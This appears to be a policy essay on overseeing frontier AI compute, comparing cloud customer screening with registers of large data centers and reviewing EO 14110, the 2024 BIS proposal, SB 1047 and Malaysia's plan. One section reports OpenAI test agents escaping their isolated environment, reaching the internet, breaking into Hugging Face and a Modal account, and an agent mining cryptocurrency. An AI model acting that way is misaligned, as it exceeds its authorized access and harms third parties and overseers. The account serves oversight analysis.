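SpaceX has been more willing to threaten suspension. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes posts in which Elon Musk said that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps for humanity, and could reclaim it if their AI did harm. Willison suspects that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm. The press release didn't mention a right to reclaim compute, and Fortune (2026) couldn't establish whether the contract included one.

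SpaceX may also want the capacity back for its own models, as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out. If it used its right to cancel, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the reason was safety or a shortage of chips.

#### Can the law fix the incentives?

A legal duty to report would remove some of these problems. The supplier could tell its customer that the law required the report, and a large enough penalty, such as the maximum in the 2024 US proposal, could outweigh the supplier's investment in the lab. Heim and colleagues also suggest spot checks on providers and possibly licenses that a provider could lose. For the closest partnerships, they raise the possibility of rules to keep the provider independent of the lab, including antitrust limits.

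Competition could weaken a duty to report that covered only some cloud companies, because labs could take their business to the others. If the duty covered all of them, their rivalry would make false reports harder to sustain. Anthropic buys from several competitors, so hiding its total use would require more than one of them to lie. OpenAI has only one known cloud supplier at Abilene, which makes collusion there easier.

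This reply is fairly convincing for chip-hours, because auditors can compare them with bills and hardware inventories. It is weaker for suspicious behavior, where the supplier must use judgment and can plausibly claim it saw nothing unusual.

### Who noticed when OpenAI's agents broke out?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, and OpenAI hadn't authorized the attack.

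The table shows who noticed each stage of the attack. Most of it comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. The account of how the attack ended comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team inside OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't understand the significance of the communication in early July |
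| June 27 | OpenAI's security monitoring | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring, after an internal system failed | OpenAI shut down the compromised system and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face | It ended the attack two days after detecting it, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and stopped the tests |

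On July 17, between the last two events, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

In its account of the detection and response, OpenAI doesn't credit any cloud company or data-center operator with noticing or stopping the agents, although it ran some of the affected systems on an outside cloud. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal later confirmed that the agents hadn't compromised the platform itself, but OpenAI doesn't say that Modal detected them.

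The incident also shows a limit of identity checks. Egan and Heim suggested in a footnote that customer verification could stop a rogue AI system from acquiring computing power, because each customer would have to be a legitimate legal entity. But OpenAI's agents used an existing Modal account that belonged to someone else, so an identity check would have found a genuine customer.

OpenAI's report doesn't establish that operators are unable to detect incidents like this, because OpenAI was explaining its own failures and had no particular reason to discuss its suppliers. The outside investigation doesn't settle the question either. On behalf of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, doesn't examine how OpenAI investigated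 the incident or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

They also concentrated on a short period. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to July 7–13. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on June 26, but nearly all the records they reviewed were from July 7 or later. Neither account covers the sighting in May.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training an AI agent, reports that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall gave the first warning of a problem when it flagged a burst of security violations from the developers' training servers early one morning. The developers had to match the times with their own records to trace the violations to their agent. They also found that it had used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency. On bare metal, a lab might run its own firewall, and the cloud company might never get the alert.

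Better detection by the operator wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or didn't act on several warnings. In June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to the right test and let the test continue. Another alert to the same people might have had the same result. Requiring the operator or OpenAI to tell somebody outside OpenAI would have been more likely to prevent the attack.

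### Regulating the lab directly

A government could directly require the lab to report its training runs and incidents, submit to audits, and give outside evaluators access. These duties don't depend on who owns the campus, and they cover information that an operator normally doesn't have.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A regulator could require this by law and audit whether OpenAI complies. Oracle couldn't do the same job from traffic records and electricity readings.

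OpenAI can also stop a particular model, although it had some trouble doing so. On July 23, its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. An operator would have had even more trouble finding it.

Thorough investigations need the lab's cooperation too. The Decoder reports that METR says outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records of their actions, interview staff and search the training data. A cloud company can't provide most of this access.

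Embedded evaluators would have this kind of access routinely, because they are outsiders who work inside the lab. Anthropic has committed to having them, according to thezvi, but it won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. In the METR investigation, a much shorter version of this idea, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, but the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

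Evaluators also have a conflict of interest when access is voluntary. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the lab's goodwill.

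Direct duties can also miss important models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI used only internally and never intended to release. A cloud company would record chip-hours for such a model just as it would for any other.

Direct duties on a known lab are therefore a good substitute for most of what customer verification would do, including incident reporting. They don't replace an independent count of the lab's computing or an outside company that can disconnect the machines if the lab refuses to stop. Heim and colleagues intended their scheme to complement rules on developers, and that still makes sense for these two functions. At Abilene, OpenAI could report its training runs and incidents to a regulator, and Oracle could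 separately report the chip-hours it had supplied and the names of any sub-tenants it knew about.

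## Would registering large facilities work better than screening customers?

Registration would probably work better than customer screening for the campuses that frontier labs use. A government could use a register of large computing sites to learn how much compute OpenAI has and which companies control it, while screening would mostly confirm OpenAI's name. Screening works better for an unknown customer who rents modest amounts from many providers, because a regulator couldn't identify that customer from any single site.

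With facility registration, the duty attaches to the site, whoever owns or rents it. The designers of a register have to decide:

- Who files. On a divided campus no single company may know everything, so either one company collects the facts from the others or each files for its own layer.
- How large a site has to be. A threshold can use electricity, the number of chips or computing speed. Electricity is the easiest to check, but speed says more about what a lab could train.
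- Which facts to report. Location and capacity are the minimum. On a campus, the names of the chip owner, the operators and the user matter at least as much.
- When to report changes. A new building takes a year or more, but a new user can take over within a month.
- Who may read the register. It could be public, confidential or partly each.
- How to check the entries. Regulators could use inspections, chip sales records, electricity bills or satellite images.

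### The cluster clause in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, included a simple form of registration. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023).

Until Commerce set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model, or about 29 days at 40% utilization.

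The wording suits a campus whose ownership and use are split among several companies. Oracle would have had to report Abilene because it apparently acquired the chips and keeps them in buildings it rents. A chip-leasing SPV would have had to report because it acquires chips, even though it doesn't run them. The lab that leases the chips might have had to report too, as the company in possession, so one cluster could have been reported twice, which is easier to deal with than no report at all.

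The order didn't make clear whether putting up the building, as Crusoe's venture did, counts as developing a cluster. It also didn't require anyone to name the cluster's user, so Oracle could have reported Abilene without mentioning OpenAI.

### Commerce's September 2024 proposal

BIS tried to turn the clause into a standing rule with a proposal published on September 11, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster. The notices would also have had to include plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer.

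BIS kept the speed threshold of 10^20 but raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center, so linked sites could count as a single cluster.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defense. Unlike the emergency law behind the 2024 customer identification proposal, it isn't limited to dealings with foreigners. BIS had already used it in January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing large models. The government might therefore be able to register American labs' campuses without a new law, though a court might ask whether a permanent register counts as an industrial survey.

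The proposal has several gaps for campuses:

- It would apply to US persons, which include companies formed under American law and their foreign branches. A foreign company that ran a cluster in Texas without an American subsidiary would apparently not have to report. In that respect the duty follows the company more than the site.
- The questions that BIS had to ask were all about models, such as who possesses the weights and how the developer tests for dangerous abilities. BIS could add others, but the text doesn't guarantee a question about who uses a cluster.
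- A new user wouldn't clearly trigger a notice. If a cloud company kept its chips and rented them to a different lab, it wouldn't have acquired or developed anything.

BIS appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the rule. The proposal cites the revoked order as part of its authority, so the government would probably have to reissue the proposal on a different legal basis, which the Defense Production Act could still provide.

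### SB 1047 and duties on cluster operators

California came close to a law that combined the two approaches. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, defined a computing cluster with the same 10^20 and 100-gigabit figures as the executive order. But it didn't create a register. Anyone operating a cluster would have had to do the following when a customer used enough compute to train a model the bill covered:

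- record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- log the internet addresses the customer used, and when;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

An analysis by a California State Assembly committee called these "know your customer" requirements. They applied to both American and foreign customers, so a cloud company in Oracle's position would have had to keep records on OpenAI. A company that used its own cluster would have had no customer to check, but would have had separate duties as a developer.

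SB 1047 doesn't suit a permanent tenant well. It required an operator to repeat its checks before "each utilization" by a returning customer, but a lab that rents a campus for years never really stops using it. It also isn't clear whether a company that runs only the building counts as operating a computing cluster. The penalties were small for this industry, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

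Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He didn't criticize the cluster duties, so the veto is little evidence of whether they would have worked. California passed its next major AI law a year later. *California SB 53* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists duties for large developers but none for cluster operators.

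### Registers of energy use

Governments already register large facilities for other reasons. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power demand report every year to a European database. They give the owner, operator, location, installed power and energy use, but not the number of AI chips or the user of each cluster. The public gets only aggregated figures.

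At Abilene's efficiency, 500 kilowatts would run the equivalent of about 620 H100s, which is close to the threshold in the November 2026 US export rule and far below 10^20 operations per second. The EU has therefore shown that a government can register sites much smaller than a frontier lab would use, though it collects the wrong facts for overseeing AI.

The US Energy Information Administration's EIA-860 survey covers power plants of one megawatt or more. Its public records name each plant's operator and, for jointly owned generators, list each owner and its share. An AI register could likewise treat a campus as one facility with several responsible companies.

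Members of Congress introduced several bills on data-center disclosure in 2026, mostly because of the strain on power and water. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would require operators to report their power and water use and would deny AI data centers a tax break. Another Senate bill would direct similar reports to states or federal agencies, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). A House bill would have the Commerce Department survey resource use, according to AIP's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026). A fourth bill, listed in FastDemocracy's *HR 8488* (2026), would require developers of AI-focused data centers to disclose information before they build.

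The stated purposes of these bills don't mention who uses the chips. A separate bill, described by the law firm King & Spalding, would require developers to list frontier models in a public registry before releasing them. The registry would not include the places where developers trained the models.

Some treaty proposals would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in declared facilities for monitoring. Such a low threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop large-scale training everywhere. A government that only wanted to track frontier labs' campuses could leave out nearly all of those sites.

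### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is planning a register that would include chip counts. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 12, 2026 that a law would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know the operator and large cloud company behind each site, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government has approved 117 data-center projects, and 55 of them are operating.

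The government wants to catch smuggling. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then re-exported them. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he wants to keep restricted chips in the country for domestic use.

The plan has since narrowed to chips under US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to introduce a data-center bill in 2027, and that the trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst quoted there says these details are missing because most operators have signed confidentiality agreements, and because colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the computers in their buildings.

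On December 1, Johari asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A sales list would let Malaysia compare what Nvidia shipped with what each site declared. Without one, it would have to rely on declarations from the companies it suspects.

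Electricity data would be a weaker check. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000 watts, but that either may draw a different amount. Power used by cooling and the rest of the servers adds more uncertainty, as do delays between import and installation. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable checks would need physical inventories or a way to track individual chips. Johari hasn't said whether the law would provide for inspections or serial numbers.

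### What can outsiders work out without a register?

Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers shows that outsiders could check, or even write, much of a registry entry without the companies' help. For Abilene, Epoch AI combines satellite and drone images with company statements, regulatory filings and a model that estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment.

Several kinds of evidence can support the same date. A Texas construction filing gave December 24, 2025 as the expected completion date for the halls in Building 2, and in satellite images three weeks later, the building looked as finished as Building 1. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 also looked complete from above, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, which Epoch AI took as a sign that they weren't fully running. In late April, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, which fit only two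 buildings, so Epoch AI estimated that the next two would start running in late May.

Someone using images alone could therefore have dated the start about two months too early. Even Epoch AI's best-supported recent figure, for six buildings in September, depends on the assumption that the chips were installed and ready when Oracle said it had "delivered" the buildings.

Epoch AI's methods vary with the design of the site. At New Carlisle, Amazon cools the servers with outside air, but Epoch AI lists the cooling as unknown. Epoch AI bases its timeline there on satellite images, filings, chip efficiency and press reports. It checks whether the roofs are finished and the backup generators are in place.

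It is harder to find out who uses a campus than how large it is. For Fairwater Atlanta, Epoch AI gives only "likely" users. A register would add little to what outsiders already know about whether these campuses exist and where they are, but it would add much more about chip counts, users, and links between sites. Satellite images would then be useful for finding unregistered campuses, or ones much larger than their register entries.

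### A sample entry for Abilene

The entry below covers the eight Stargate buildings. Microsoft's two buildings next door would have their own entry. "Disclosed," "reported," "estimated" and "inferred" have the same meanings as in the earlier comparison of sites.

| Item | Entry | Who would file it | Evidence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium's campus; sale or ground lease not specified | Building owner | Disclosed in part |
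| Building owner | Venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Building owner | Disclosed |
| Building operator | Crusoe | Crusoe | Disclosed |
| Building tenant | Oracle | Building owner | Reported |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Oracle | Reported |
| Hardware and cloud-service operator | Oracle | Oracle | Reported |
| User | OpenAI; no known sub-tenants | Oracle, confirmed by OpenAI | Reported |
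| Chips | Close to 400,000 Nvidia processors when complete | Oracle | Inferred |
| IT power | 618 MW on September 10, 2026; 824 MW on November 1 | Crusoe and Oracle, separately | Disclosed; estimated |
| Peak computing rate | 2.02 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second | Oracle | Estimated |
| Fast links to other sites | Unknown | Oracle | None |
| Who can stop the work | Crusoe for power, Oracle for servers, OpenAI for individual jobs | Each company | Inferred |

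Epoch AI's estimate of Abilene's computing rate, which is for 8-bit numbers, is about 20 times the 10^20 threshold. With 16-bit numbers, it would be about ten times the threshold. Neither the executive order nor the 2024 proposal specified which number length to use. Any one of Abilene's eight buildings would exceed the threshold either way, but the choice would matter for a smaller site. With the same equipment, a site would reach the threshold at about 41 megawatts of IT power if 8-bit speed counted, and at about 82 megawatts if 16-bit speed did. A new rule should specify the number length or use a measure that adjusts for it, as the export rule does.

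If two companies report on the same building separately, the regulator can easily check one report against the other. Epoch AI's figures for one building are 103 megawatts and about 50,000 processors, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts per processor, including the rest of the server and the network. If Crusoe reported 103 megawatts for a building and Oracle reported 30,000 processors of the same type, the regulator would have a good reason to ask what uses the other 40 megawatts. Oracle would have to explain the difference, though the explanation could be harmless, such as extra storage servers.

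Each company should be legally responsible only for what it can know. OpenAI, for example, would have to certify that it had no sub-tenants.

### The two approaches on four cases

The case for registration is strongest when a known lab occupies a dedicated campus. At New Carlisle, an identity check would add almost nothing, but a register would show the government the site's capacity, its planned growth and which company to call in an emergency. Unlike the 2024 customer identification proposal, a register would also cover a lab that installs its own chips in a rented building.

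Screening works better when an unknown customer rents many small clusters. Suppose a company rents 2,000 H100-equivalents from each of 50 cloud providers. Together they can perform about 10^20 16-bit operations per second, but no single cluster comes near the threshold. Some of the data centers might be registered because of their total size, but their entries would list the operators and not every customer. Screening would at least give each provider a name to record. Someone would still have to combine the 50 records, and the customer could make that difficult by using several shell companies. The customer would also have trouble using the scattered clusters for one large training run, because the connections between them would be slow.

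Spreading one job over linked sites complicates both approaches. Three linked data centers with 4 × 10^19 operations per second each would escape the executive order's single-site test, although together they exceed the threshold. The 2024 proposal would probably cover them if the links were fast enough, but it refers to "data center networking", and a company could argue that long-distance fiber is something else. Screening works if one provider runs all three sites, because that provider can add up the chip-hours. If three providers run them, each sees only its own share, and a register that named the user at every site would be the easier way to find the total. The regulator would still need network records or a report from the lab to tell whether the lab had used the sites together.

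Anthropic's use of SpaceX's Colossus 1 shows why a register needs to record users as well as owners. An entry that named only SpaceX would be accurate but badly misleading, since a rival lab has the computing capacity. SpaceX knew its customer from the start, so screening would have identified Anthropic immediately. Under the 2024 proposal's schedule, the first regular notice after the May 2026 deal would have been due on July 15, and a change of user might not have been reportable at all. A register could solve both problems by requiring notice within, say, ten days when a new user or sub-tenant takes a large share of the site.

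### Security, confidentiality and cost

A public register could help saboteurs and spies if it listed who can shut down which servers or showed the fiber routes between sites. Hiding the addresses would achieve little, because the locations of the largest campuses are already public and Epoch AI publishes satellite images of them. The public part could give each site's name, approximate capacity and main companies, while the regulator kept the rest confidential. Foreign intelligence agencies would still target the confidential part, which is a good reason not to collect network diagrams or security plans that the regulator doesn't need.

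Companies would also object to revealing their tenants, chip orders and expansion plans to competitors, but this is a stronger objection to publication than to registration. Under the 2024 proposal, the Defense Production Act would have barred BIS from publishing companies' answers unless the president decided that secrecy harmed national defense. Confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires, and Malaysia had trouble getting customer data partly because operators previously had no legal duty to disclose it. Where a company such as QTS refuses to name its tenant, the regulator could learn the name immediately and the public could learn it later.

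Cost is the weakest objection for large sites. BIS estimated that the 2024 proposal would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. More companies would qualify now, and inspections would add to the cost, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of a single campus. A treaty-style threshold of 16 chips would be much more expensive, because universities and ordinary businesses would have to file too.

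Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 also applies to registers. A cluster's size doesn't show how dangerous its models are, and a government that watched only the largest sites could develop what he called "a false sense of security". The complaint is weaker against a duty to report a site than against safety rules for a model, because an unnecessary entry is a small burden and doesn't stop anyone from training. But a regulator still shouldn't treat an unregistered cluster as safe. Chips also keep improving, so a fixed speed threshold covers smaller sites each year. The 2023 order addressed this by requiring Commerce to update its definitions regularly.
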